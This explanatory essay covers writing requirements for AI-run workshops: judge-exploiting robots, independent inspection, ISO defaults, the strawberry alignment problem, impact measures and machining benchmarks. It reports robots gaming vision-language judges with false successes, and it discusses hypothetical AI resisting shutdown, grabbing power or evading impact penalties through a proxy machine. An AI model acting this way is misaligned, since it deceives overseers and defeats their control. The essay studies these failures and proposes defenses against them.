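Many developers now use a vision-language model in place of the person. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), Schroeder, Weng and colleagues had robots learn 40 tasks from scratch, most in simulation, with no reward except a model's running estimate of their progress. With GPT-5 estimating progress, robots succeeded at least half the time on only seven tasks. In most of the failures, the estimate was high because the robot had found something that looked like progress. Some robots learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that the model reported success with high confidence, much like the hand in 2017. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a similar result for a task with a nut, in which the predicted reward kept rising although the robot never completed the task.

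Schroeder and colleagues trained their own judge, SOLE-R1, partly on videos of failed attempts, and it did better, with 24 tasks at 50% or more. It usually failed by giving the robot too little reward to learn from. In a review of 100 attempts across all the judges, reporting success that clearly hadn't happened accounted for 42% of GPT-5's failures and 9% of SOLE-R1's.

Those experiments show that robots exploit judges, but they don't give error rates before and after training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The judge was Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots at work. Over five training runs, success rose from 17.2% to 27.4% of attempts, but wrong-drawer failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer, also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. A developer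 who watched only the success rate would have thought that Robometer was working. When the researchers instead used the simulator's own record of the middle drawer as the reward, success rose to 31.1% and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

The policies trained in simulation behaved similarly on a real robot arm. In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a red cube that stood next to a similar-looking decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes picked up from one of the two positions. The robot learned to stack the decoy when it was in that position, but training eliminated this mistake when the red cube was there instead.

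Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, directly measured how often a fixed judge accepted failures as successes when a simulated robot tried to put a cube in a tray. They trained the robot on the simulator's record of success, so it gained nothing by fooling the judge. Even so, after training the judge accepted a larger share of the failures in which the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor. In the failures that remained, the cube was more often below the tray's rim, where the camera couldn't see the gap beneath it. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures with the cube held below the rim and none of 160 with the cube held above it.

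| Study and reward used in training | Measure | Before or without training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, simulation, Robometer | Wrong drawer, share of attempts | 14.1% | 25.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, real robot, Robometer | Wrong drawer, share of attempts | 8.3% | 24.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, one cube arrangement, Robometer | Wrong cube stacked, share of attempts | 20% | 69% |
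| Guan and colleagues, simulator's record | Held cubes that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Guan and colleagues, simulator's record | Held and accepted, share of attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The last two rows describe the same robot. It made far fewer mistakes after training, so fewer got past the judge, but the judge missed a larger share of those that remained. The result comes from one judge, one task and one camera. About half of the increase in that share also appeared when the researchers refitted the robot's controller to all its attempts, good and bad, so learning from successes explains only part of it.

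### Why an error rate changes during training

A judge's rate of false acceptance is an average over different kinds of failure. If a share w₁ of the failures is of one kind, and the judge accepts a share b₁ of those, and so on, then

b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

In one set of drawer trials, a success test based on Robometer accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures. Suppose it accepts 5% of all other failures. Before training, wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of all failures, so the share of failures the test accepts is b = 0.17 × 0.89 + 0.83 × 0.05 ≈ 19%. After training they made up 34%, which raises b to about 34% even though the test is the same. Navasardyan and colleagues measured error rates on public collections of ordinary attempts, so those rates describe only the mixtures of failures in those collections.

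Training changes the mixture in a fairly predictable way. In a simple model that Luo and colleagues use, each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to

e^(r/β),

where r is its score and β reflects how strongly training holds the robot to its original behaviour. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Take β = 0.5, and assume that each attempt scores the average for its kind. The three shares are then multiplied by 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 30% successes, 23% wrong-drawer failures and 47% other failures, which is close to what happened.

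Robometer scored successes slightly above wrong-drawer failures, but it scored both well above attempts in which little happened, so both became more common. This problem doesn't show up in the usual accuracy test, in which a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. A success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Bedi points out that training only on attempts a judge accepts carries the same risk, because a false success becomes an example to imitate. Guan and colleagues tested whether the number of these errors or their pattern matters. They trained on examples chosen by a judge, then repeated the training after shuffling its verdicts among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. Shuffling kept the number of errors the same but made their placement random. In the worst setting, the robot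 succeeded 75.8% of the time with the real verdicts and 92.8% with the shuffled ones. The real verdicts clearly led to more of the targeted failures in four of eight settings, so the pattern matters in some cases but not all.

Studies of language models have similar findings. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Training can raise the judge's acceptance rate by increasing either the share of answers that are correct or the share that are wrong but accepted. Whether it increases the wrong answers depends partly on whether the model ever finds the flaw by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when a judge wrongly rewarded the word "python", the share of problems solved at the first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. A rare flaw may therefore do no harm,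 or it may come to dominate the model's answers completely, and an error rate measured on ordinary attempts won't show which will happen.

### Inspection outside the maker's control

Guan and colleagues got mixed results from raising the judge's pass mark. In three settings, the robot's final success rate rose by about 11 percentage points. In another, the stricter mark rejected so many good examples that success fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. Adding a second camera gave steadier results, with final success between 93.8% and 97.4% in all eight settings, compared with 97.0% for training on the simulator's record. The judge was the same model, but the second camera's angle showed the gap that the rim had hidden.

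Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. The developer collects between 120 and 512 attempts by the untrained robot and labels each one, using the simulator's own record in simulation. For a real robot, a person can label the attempts by watching videos. The developer then compares the judge's average score for wrong-object failures with its average score for the attempts those failures could replace. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. It also requires far fewer attempts than a training run, which takes 5,040. But someone has to think of the failure beforehand, and the untrained robot has to commit it at least occasionally.

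They also fixed the scoring. After each simulated attempt, software moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting position, redrew the pictures and had Robometer score those. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer failures on the real robot were 10.8% instead of 24.2%. The method works only where software can reset the scene.

If a better judge's verdicts guide training, the robot will learn to satisfy that judge too, so the buyer needs an inspection whose results aren't used in training. One option is an unannounced functional test. The buyer picks delivered shafts at random and runs them in pumps, so the maker can't give the tested shafts special care. Destructive sampling, such as cutting shafts open to look for internal cracks, can also reveal faults that no camera or micrometer would find.

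Unannounced and destructive tests both have to rely on samples. If 20 shafts in a batch of 1,000 are bad, a random sample of 59 will miss all of them 29% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the buyer has to test 138, which uses up nearly a seventh of the batch if the test is destructive. Sampling works best when a fault affects many parts, as is likely when a robot has learned a trick and repeats it. It is no use for a single mirror that must not be broken, and checking the mirror with a second instrument of a different design is better. None of these robot studies tried unannounced or destructive tests, so the case for them rests on this reasoning rather than on trials.

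The inspector also needs access and authority. At Perkin-Elmer, quality inspectors reported to the manager of the project they were checking and didn't know that technicians were assembling the null corrector behind a locked door. Some technical staff were deeply worried about the conflicting results, but there is no sign that they formally raised this outside their division. NASA's investigators wanted inspectors to report separately to top management and to have the power to stop work. In an AI workshop, the team training the robot would therefore not choose the sample, run the test or decide whether a failed batch can ship.

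## Defaults, methods and side effects that a requirement leaves unsaid

An inspector with the power to stop work can enforce only the obligations the maker has, and most of those don't appear on the drawing. The marks on a drawing of the pump shaft might fit on a postcard, but a shop that agrees to make the shaft also accepts many pages of rules by reference. Other obligations cover how the shop does the work, because no inspection of the finished part could check them. And some things aren't prohibited in writing because no designer expects a maker to do them.

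### What a short drawing brings with it

Because "30 h7" invokes ISO's whole system of standards, it settles several questions the designer never mentioned.

| Question about "30 h7" | Default answer | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| At what temperature? | 20 °C | ISO 1 |
| Under what load? | None, not even the shaft's own weight | ISO 8015 |
| Which diameter? | The distance between two opposite points | ISO 14405-1 |
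| How sure must the supplier be? | At least 95% | ISO 14253-1 |

The temperature matters most for long parts. Suppose an aluminium rail must be 500 ± 0.1 mm and the workshop is at 30 °C. Aluminium grows by about 23 millionths of its length per degree, so a rail that is exactly 500 mm at 20 °C will be 500 × 0.000023 × 10 = 0.115 mm too long in the workshop. An inspector who measures it with a laser and doesn't correct for temperature will reject it, but one who compares it with a steel gauge in the same room will pass it, because the gauge has grown by about half as much. By default, the limits apply to the rail at 20 °C, even if nobody will ever use it at that temperature, so the rail meets the requirement.

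Some engineers dislike being bound by a document that the drawing doesn't name. ISO 8015 lets a designer write "Tolerancing ISO 8015" near the title block but doesn't require it. According to BSI's *BS EN ISO 8015:2011*, the British edition of the standard, the UK committee voted against its adoption in Europe because it wanted the note on every drawing to be read under ISO's rules.

The committee's worry applies even more to an AI system, because it may have learned from drawings made under several standards. The American standard, ASME Y14.5, normally requires a shaft to fit inside a perfect cylinder of its largest permitted size. The lobed shaft that passes "30 ± 0.1" under ISO's default would therefore fail under the American one. A system that assumed the wrong standard could follow every number on the drawing and still make scrap. A short note on the drawing naming the standard would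 prevent this.

### Dimensions without limits

A plate with a carefully toleranced hole also has a length, a thickness and corners. If the designer wrote limits for all of them, the important limits would be hard to find, so general tolerances cover the rest. Under ISO's *General tolerances* (ISO 2768-1, 1989), the designer writes "ISO 2768-m" near the title block, where "m" stands for the medium class. A 100 mm length with no limits of its own may then vary by 0.3 mm either way. The fine class would allow 0.15 mm, and the very coarse class 1.5 mm.

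ISO's reason, given in the standard's introduction, is that tolerancing should be complete so that "nothing shall be implied or left to judgement" in the workshop or the inspection department. But a later clause still requires judgement, because a part that exceeds a general tolerance should not be rejected automatically if it can still do its job, unless the drawing states otherwise. The buyer may have to keep a 100.4 mm plate, which is 0.1 mm over the limit, if it fits.

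This departs from the all-or-nothing reading that ISO 8015 prescribes for limits in general, which is sensible because no one calculated the 0.3 mm from what the plate has to do. An AI system therefore has to treat two numbers on the same drawing differently. A bore 0.001 mm over its own limit fails, but a length 0.1 mm over a general tolerance has to be judged by whether the plate still works. The system that made the plate may not know what the plate has to fit, so it is badly placed to make that judgment alone.

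A general tolerance also assumes a certain kind of manufacturing process. ISO 2768-2, the companion standard for shape and position, mainly covered features made by cutting material away. For any other process, BSI's *General tolerances* calls for a special examination of whether customary workshop accuracy is good enough. A robot that prints the plate in plastic has no customary accuracy, so someone has to measure how accurately it prints before the default is much use.

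In 2021 ISO replaced ISO 2768-2 with ISO 22081, which it reviewed and confirmed in 2026. The new standard has no ready-made classes, so designers have to choose the values. It warns that a general tolerance may overlook an important function or be tighter than the function needs. Its general size tolerance also doesn't cover dimensions that aren't sizes, such as the height of a step. ISO 2768-1 is still published, though ISO has marked it for revision. Decades of drawings probably contain far more of the old notes than the new ones, so a model trained on them could easily apply a withdrawn standard to a new part.

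### When the method is part of the requirement

Defaults fill gaps in what a buyer can check, but a buyer can't check some of a weld's most important properties. An X-ray shows bubbles well but can miss a thin crack that lies flat across the beam. In some steels, trapped hydrogen opens cracks a day or two after welding. No test that leaves the joint intact shows whether the steel beside the weld has become brittle, so an engineer has to cut the joint up to find out for certain.

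Factories therefore control how welders work. They first weld test plates under a written procedure, cut them into strips, and bend and pull the strips until they break. If the strips are strong enough, later welds must stay within the same ranges for variables such as current, speed and filler metal, so that the test results are evidence of their strength too, even though they are never cut.

One of the quantities they control is the heat that goes into each millimetre of weld, which is roughly

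heat input = voltage × current / travel speed.

Welding at 25 volts, 200 amps and 5 mm per second puts 1,000 joules of heat into each millimetre of weld. Suppose a robot rewarded for finishing quickly doubles its speed. The heat input falls to 500 joules per millimetre, so the steel cools faster and may turn hard and brittle, although the weld could look just as neat. A speed limit that seems arbitrary may be the only protection against this.

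A buyer who controls the welding method may miss a better one, so the trade allows new methods after new tests. If the robot proposes a faster procedure, it can weld another set of test plates, which someone else then breaks to check the welds. But the results apply to later welds only if the procedure lists everything that affects the joint. If it doesn't say to keep the welding rods dry, a robot that stores them in a wet corner may follow the procedure and still produce cracked joints.

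### Two strawberries on a plate

An engineering drawing does not tell the maker to avoid harmful side effects, such as flooding the building. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that an AI system might need to be told, and that telling it would be hard. His example, in MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), is the deliberately odd task of putting on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares adds the final condition that the AI should "then do nothing else".

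Yudkowsky chose the cellular level because it would force the AI to invent its own biotechnology and is clearly physically possible. The task involves no deep moral question, but he expects the convenient ways to do it to include building other superintelligences, preventing anyone from shutting the system down, and putting giant fortresses around the strawberries to bring the chance of success as close to 1 as possible. He thinks that getting the strawberries "without destroying the universe" is 90% of the work of alignment, if not 99%. He doesn't think the problem is impossible, but he fears that solving it will take two years longer than building the AI.

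According to Soares, copying at the cellular level shows that the AI is capable, and getting strawberries instead of some other result shows that people can direct it. He says that stopping afterwards shows either that the AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, or that it understands very well what people mean by doing nothing.

As a tolerance statement, the task is incomplete, but it does specify what needn't match, which many drawings fail to do.

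| Question | What the task states | What an inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Which characteristics? | Cells | Whether their number, type, position, shape and contents all count |
| How closely? | "Identical" | How far apart two matching cells may be, and how many cells may have no match |
| At what moment? | Nothing | A time, since picked fruit loses water and its cells die |
| Measured how? | Nothing | A way to see cells deep inside a fruit without cutting it |

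The number of mismatches a requirement permits greatly affects how accurate the AI must be. Suppose each strawberry has a volume of 15 cubic centimetres and its cells are 0.1 mm across, which gives about 15 million cells. If the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of getting each cell wrong, independently of the others, a pair has 15 mismatches on average. The chance that a pair is identical is e⁻¹⁵, or about one in 3 million. To have a 95% chance of making an identical pair, the AI would need an error rate of about one in 290 million, almost 300 times lower. But if the requirement allowed 25 mismatches, which no one would taste, the original error rate would be good enough more than 99% of the time.

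Measurement can conflict with the last condition, "do nothing else". If the only way to compare the inner cells is to slice the fruit, inspection destroys the strawberries the task requires. The AI could grow 60 pairs by the same process, slice 59 and put the last on the plate. That would give reasonable evidence that the process works, but it would also produce 118 strawberries that nobody requested. The task leaves open whether that breaks the condition.

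### What the critics say

As some readers object, "identical at the cellular level" isn't a scientific concept, but the table suggests that a biologist could fix the wording with a page of definitions. The argument only requires the task to be hard and physically possible, which it would be under most reasonable choices of limit.

One critic of "nothing else" points out that the atoms for the strawberries have to come from somewhere, and that even research done entirely in simulation uses electricity. A defender of the task replies that the phrase means the AI shouldn't steer or directly change the large-scale state of the world. People could put all the resources in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary, and let the AI work there, much as a factory fences off a robot. This sets a boundary for the materials, but it doesn't specify how large a change outside the stadium would violate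 "nothing else".

The same critic would prefer a test in which a robot walks into an unfamiliar home and makes coffee, because people could easily see whether it had disturbed anything. The defender answers that this is too easy because a person could steer the robot by remote control, so the test wouldn't show whether people can direct a system that does things they don't understand.

Another critic doubts that alignment requires passing the strawberry test. An AI that cared about people would find it hard to do nothing after putting the strawberry on a plate, while nearly two people die every second. Training might also favour general habits over a single act, so a system that had learned to make one strawberry would go on to make more. On this view, an AI that stops after one task may be harder to build than one that is safe and useful. The reply is that the task resembles, in kind and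 in difficulty, the single decisive actions that some researchers hope an early AI could take to end the danger from later ones. That reply will convince only people who share the hope. In a workshop, though, stopping is an ordinary request. A robot can bore one hole and put the drill down without being indifferent to human life or stopping for ever.

Others question whether the task requires a brilliant AI. One of them estimated that a thousand people could do it in a hundred years by trial and error, growing fruit from genetically identical ovules under tightly controlled conditions. A sceptic replied that small differences between cells would increase as the cells divided, and the proposer agreed that the process would need fine corrections throughout. The plan also includes stripping the plant's genes to the minimum that still counts as a strawberry. This would make the copying easier,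 and it shows another missing limit, because the task doesn't specify what a strawberry must contain.

### Putting a number on "nothing else"

Read literally, "do nothing else" allows zero change to anything in the world except the strawberries, and no maker could meet that tolerance. Impact measures are attempts to replace the zero with a quantity. The developer subtracts a penalty from the system's score in proportion to how much the system has changed the rest of the world.

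Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one such measure, relative reachability, in 2018. It penalises a system for closing off situations that would otherwise have remained possible. In its simplest form,

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(0, R(b, s) − R(c, s)).

Here c is the current situation and b is the baseline it is compared with. The sum runs over N possible situations s. R is 1 if the robot can get from the first situation to the second, and 0 if it can't. The full version gives partial credit for situations that take a long time to reach.

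Suppose a robot needs a clamp that is holding someone else's casting. The casting can be clamped, loose or broken, so N is 3. In the baseline it is clamped and all three states are reachable. If the robot loosens the clamp, all three remain reachable and the penalty is 0. If it knocks the casting down and breaks it, only "broken" remains reachable and the penalty is 2/3. If boring the hole earns 1 point and the developer multiplies the penalty by 3, a robot that bores the hole but breaks the casting scores 1 − 2 = −1, so it would do better to leave the hole unbored.

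The calculation counts damage to the casting only if somebody has included the casting in the robot's description of the workshop. The first tests used small grid worlds in which a program could list every situation, but no one can do that for a real workshop.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed soon afterwards, avoids part of this problem. It gives the system a set of other goals, which may be arbitrary, and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them, for better or worse. A robot that took control of every machine in the building could achieve almost any goal better than before, so it would receive a large penalty even if it broke nothing.

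Every measure of this kind needs a baseline, and each of the usual choices can cause trouble.

| Baseline | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the robot started | It resists changes that other people make | It stops a colleague from sawing a plate in half |
| The world if the robot had never acted | It undoes its own good work | It catches a casting that is about to fall off a conveyor, earns its reward, then puts the casting back to fall |
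| The world if the robot does nothing at this step | It may ignore harm that appears later | It loosens a pipe that bursts overnight |

Predicting further ahead helps with the burst pipe only if the prediction is right. Stuart Armstrong, who made the argument about satisficers, also pointed out a loophole in measures based on the system's own abilities. The system could build a second machine to do the work and limit itself so that its own abilities appear unchanged. This is close to the first side effect Yudkowsky expected.

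The strawberries are an especially hard case for a penalty on gaining abilities. Any AI that can copy fruit cell by cell has gained a technology with many other uses, so a penalty strong enough to prevent a power grab might also prevent the task. Boring a hole gives a robot hardly any new abilities, so a crude penalty could distinguish fairly well between using the drill and taking over the building, if it came with a decent list of things to protect.

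### Handing a trade's defaults to an AI

A buyer can specify published defaults by naming them, provided that the system has the text. The buyer should also give the edition, because standards change, and say which rule wins if two conflict. ISO 8015 ranks its standards and lets a more specific one override a general one. Long chains of references are riskier because each link adds a document that the system may misread or only partly recall. Perry's memorandum on military specifications limited such chains to the first link for human contractors.

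General tolerances don't transfer so easily, because they assume a certain kind of maker. There is also no document to cite for unwritten habits, such as leaving another person's clamp alone, and experiments are needed to find out how much of that knowledge language models already have. Soares would expect even well-learned habits to fail once a system became far more capable. He imagines a team that successfully trains an AI not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, then finds that the AI loses this restraint when its abilities suddenly increase. One commenter on his post thinks corrigibility is too poorly defined to add to a narrow task, and would rather have AI learn its user's preferences directly. No workshop has tested either view on a system that capable.

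ISO 8015 lets a company replace ISO's defaults with its own, and a workshop could now do the same for a robot's conduct. Its house rules could list the tools the robot may use, the areas it may enter, the power it may draw and the person it must ask before exceeding these limits. A single line on each job would invoke all the rules. Before cutting any metal, the robot could write out every obligation it thinks the drawing and the house rules impose, including the temperature, the general tolerances and the things it must leave alone. An engineer who reads what the robot wrote can spot a withdrawn standard or a missing clamp in a few minutes.

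## How well current AI systems read and meet tolerances

To make a part from a drawing, a robot has to read the drawing, plan how to produce the part, and carry out the plan. A system can be good at one of these and bad at another. For instance, it might read a shaft's limits correctly and then plan a cut that bends the shaft. Researchers have mostly tested the three abilities separately, which helps show where a written requirement needs the most detail.

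### Reading the drawing

*MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains about 21,000 questions on 3,281 mechanical drawings from textbooks, handbooks and design platforms. Some questions require reading a labelled diameter, while others require matching a feature across two views, working out a missing dimension or finding a contradiction. On the tenth of the questions held out for testing, the best general-purpose model, GLM-4.6V, scored 78.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 77.3%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on such questions scored 84.9%.

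Gemini scored 87.7% and the specially trained model 90.7% in a category that combines tolerances with plain dimensions, datums and surface roughness. The scores don't isolate tolerance symbols, which are probably harder to read than plain dimensions. There is no human score for comparison. Even 90.7% is low for a whole drawing. If a drawing has 20 such annotations and the errors are independent, the model has about a 14% chance (0.907²⁰) of reading them all correctly. Errors probably cluster on crowded drawings, so the true share of perfect readings is likely to be higher. But the researchers kept many questions only if several strong models agreed on the answer, which may have removed some of the hardest questions.

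Models had more trouble with the notes on a drawing. People building the collection had to correct 43.7% of the technical requirements that models extracted, often because a model misstated a heat treatment or a chamfer. In one sample drawing, these notes include the line that sets the general tolerance class, so a mistake there could change the limits on every dimension that doesn't specify its own.

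*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used stricter marking. It asked 377 questions about 107 complete sheets from mechanical engineering, architecture and transport, and counted an answer as correct only if every essential item in it was right. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.7% across the three fields and scored 58.8% on mechanical drawings. The study has no human baseline or separate tolerance score either.

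Its error analysis is more useful than the totals. In a sample of wrong answers, only 12% came from misreading a number, symbol or other local detail. In another 17%, the model attached the detail to the wrong object, and in 47% it got a relation between objects or views wrong. In the remaining 23%, it failed when combining the evidence. A model may therefore read "30.000 to 30.033" correctly but apply it to the wrong hole. Giving four models enlarged, overlapping crops along with the full sheet raised their average score from 36.4% to 49.3%, so a workshop should at least supply close-ups.

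Models also struggle when the viewpoint changes. In *Blueprint2CAD*, Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026) showed six models a front-view drawing and a shaded picture, usually from another direction, and asked whether both showed the same part. The models were right 52% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An engineer might also get some of these pairs wrong, because a front view can hide features that are visible from above.

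Models do better when the requirement is text. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) described mechanisms such as a Newton's cradle in words, with every mass, length and starting position, and asked models for code to simulate them. The best model succeeded on 91.4% of the tasks with rigid bodies, but tasks with parts that bend were considerably harder. Simulating a cradle is a different job from reading a drawing, so the gap may not come from the format alone. A fair test would give the same models each requirement both as a drawing and as text.

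Until someone runs that test, the cautious choice is to send a table with the drawing that names each feature, its limits and the surfaces to measure from. The robot's own list of obligations should then give each feature's location, so that a limit attached to the wrong hole is easier to spot. The exact scores are probably already out of date, because the newest models tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in Kou and colleagues' study and GPT-5.6 in Li and colleagues' study. Difficulty with relations between features may last longer, because it was still the largest source of errors in the later study.

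### Planning the cuts

For *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), Adam Karvonen asked the leading models to plan the machining of a small brass part. Karvonen, an AI researcher who had machined prototype rocket parts, considered the job routine. Most models missed plainly visible holes and flat faces. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features about one time in four, but it usually proposed physically impossible clamping, typically with the clamp covering the place where a hole had to go. Its plans also didn't account for the risk that the part, which was more than ten times as long as it was wide, would bend or vibrate under the tool.

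Karvonen's own solution was to start with a much thicker bar and cut the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the surrounding metal supports the part. Textbooks usually recommend several light passes. Machinists learn the exception from a mentor and few write it down, so it is unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

In 2026 Andy, an engineer who co-founded the company Amodo, turned the same idea into a scored test in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Andy gave models drawings of two lathe parts and marked each plan against 30 to 50 pass/fail checks. The models did several things well. They always rejected a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm to hold it by. On finishing cuts, they fairly consistently aimed for the middle of the tolerance band.

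The models also left out steps they had performed correctly elsewhere, such as supporting the free end of the bar or resetting the position readout after trimming the end face. Either omission can make every later dimension wrong. A plan that passes 38 of 40 checks scores 95%, but it will usually still scrap the part. No model produced a full working plan for the harder part. Asking a model to review its own plan didn't raise the scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

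The class of an M10 thread appeared only in the drawing's title block, and the models usually missed that it required the bar to be slightly under 10 mm before threading. A buyer could reduce such errors by writing the limit beside the feature, and could list support and readout resets as steps that a separate program checks. The output format also had a place for comments to the designer, which Gemini used to point out an unusually shallow centre hole while still following the drawing. Adding a similar field to a specification takes almost no effort.

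Karvonen and Andy each relied on their own judgement of one or two parts, and newer models have done much better on a larger test. In *MillBill* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote machining programs for 100 parts. They received an exact computer model of each part instead of a drawing, so they had no symbols to misread. A simulator then cut the parts and measured how much of the intended surface was within tolerance.

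| Permitted error either way (mm) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | MillBill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.3% |
| 0.1 | 94.3% | 83.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.2 | 95.3% | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.5 | 95.6% | 88.2% | 98.1% |

In the MillBill system, a small open model chooses the tools and the order of operations, while conventional software calculates every movement and checks the result. The software alone, without a language model, scored 97.0% at 0.1 mm. The same small model scored 7.9% when it wrote its own programs, which is less than uncut blocks would score. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra somewhat favors MillBill, because MillBill could revise its programs using the simulator that scored them, and Astra could not. On its first attempt, MillBill scored 95.6%, only slightly ahead of Astra.

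The table also shows that loosening the tolerance tenfold brings only another 5.4 percentage points of the surface of GPT-6 Astra's part within the limit. The remaining 4.4% is off by more than half a millimetre. According to *MillBill*, the main causes were mistakes in turning the part to cut its sides and in allowing for the size of the tool. A simulation before cutting would catch many of these mistakes, so the requirements for an AI-run workshop should include one.

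These percentages don't give the share of usable parts. A plate 200 mm square and 20 mm thick would score 98% even if its only feature, a 30 mm bore, were completely wrong, because the bore is about 2% of the surface. The limits are also loose for a running fit. An error of 0.05 mm either way at the surface lets a bore's diameter vary by a total of 0.2 mm, about six times the 0.033 mm tolerance on the pump's hole. The simulator also leaves out clamping, bending and tool wear. GPT-6 Astra is probably better at geometry than the models in the two earlier tests, but the result doesn't show whether it would support a slender bar.

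### Moving the parts

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) tested how well language models could operate a simulated arm in a kitchen. A typical task was to put a plate on a stove, which leaves far more room for error than seating a shaft. When the models chose each movement from camera images and force readings, they completed 0 to 5.5% of attempts, depending on the model.

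The researchers added a cursor that a model could place on the camera image to learn which object was there and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, the cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps of the whole image made little difference. A requirement that gives the robot a direct measurement of the distance that matters may therefore be more useful than one that gives it a richer picture.

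The researchers also paired the models with MolmoAct, a network already trained to turn images and an instruction into arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. Every model did far better than when it controlled the arm directly, but on familiar tasks all of them did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because they overrode sound movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone, some models helped a little, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. Instructions to such a system should state when it may override the controller, for example only after a force sensor detects a slip.

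Trials with a real four-legged robot showed a similar problem with distance. The task was to walk to within one metre of a table, and the most common failure was to stop short. The limit was clear, but the models misjudged how far the robot was from the table, so a tighter or more explicit limit would not have helped. In another run, a model judged that a small bin was safely to the left of a mark on its camera image. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

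The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which later models have replaced. Success rose unevenly across generations, so the 5.5% is probably too low for current models. The large effect of tools and controllers is more likely to hold, because it appeared in both strong and weak models.

### A robot on a car assembly line

The humanoid robot Figure 02 worked with looser tolerances and a stricter timetable at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where other robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the robot's requirements and some of its results.

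| Measure | Requirement or target | Reported result | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of each part | Within a 5 mm tolerance | None | |
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds, 37 of them for loading | None | |
| Cycles with all three parts loaded correctly | Above 99% per shift | None | |
| Human interventions | Zero per shift | None | |
| Parts loaded | None stated | More than 90,000 | Figure |
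| Running time | None stated | More than 1,250 hours | Figure |
| Cars the robot helped to build | None stated | More than 30,000 | Figure and BMW |

BMW's announcement (Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*) confirms the number of cars and calls the pilot a success, but it gives no accuracy, cycle time or count of interventions. BMW then began a second project, in which the newer Figure 03 sorts parts into trolleys. In June 2026, eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* reported that the company was expanding its humanoid tests at Spartanburg and Leipzig. Since BMW continued, it was presumably satisfied with some aspect of the pilot, though not necessarily with the 99% figure.

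The published totals don't show whether the robot met its targets. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages 150 seconds per cycle, compared with the 84-second target. The robot may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, or the hours may include testing. Figure or BMW could answer the question by publishing the cycle times, failed loads and interventions for each shift.

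The targets also have to be consistent with each other. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a success rate of 99% permits four bad loads. If the goal is also zero interventions, the robot has to notice and correct those four by itself, and a complete requirement would state how it should do so.

The 5 mm tolerance is about 150 times as wide as the one on the pump's hole, and the robot repeated one task at one fixture. The trial is evidence that a humanoid can do useful factory work when engineers have arranged the task around it, but not that it could assemble closely fitting parts. In Anthropic's tests, a model that received an image typically took 5 to 15 seconds to reply, even without extended reasoning, so it could make between two and seven decisions in the 37 seconds allowed for loading. Limits on force and position would have to be built into the faster controller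 that moves the arm, because a language model that read them in its instructions would often react too late.

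## A worked specification for a robot assembly task

The robotics company Figure published targets for its robot at BMW but no rule for what the robot should do after a bad load. A smaller job is easier to specify in full. Suppose a robot has to drill four holes in an aluminium plate 10 mm thick and bolt on a bracket that carries a distance sensor. The plate is part of a conveyor that shakes, the sensor has to sit 40 mm above the plate, and a technician replaces the sensor once a year. The owner's first instruction, "attach the bracket securely", leaves out all of these conditions.

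| What the robot might do | Why it defeats the purpose |
|---|---|
| Glue the bracket to the plate | The technician can't remove it |
| Bolt it on with the sensor facing the plate | The sensor can't see the conveyor |
| Use one very tight bolt | It holds today, but shaking may loosen it |
| Tighten four bolts until the bracket cracks | The bracket may break later |
| Drill through a cable behind the plate | The conveyor stops |
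| Take bolts from the next machine's guard | The next machine becomes dangerous |

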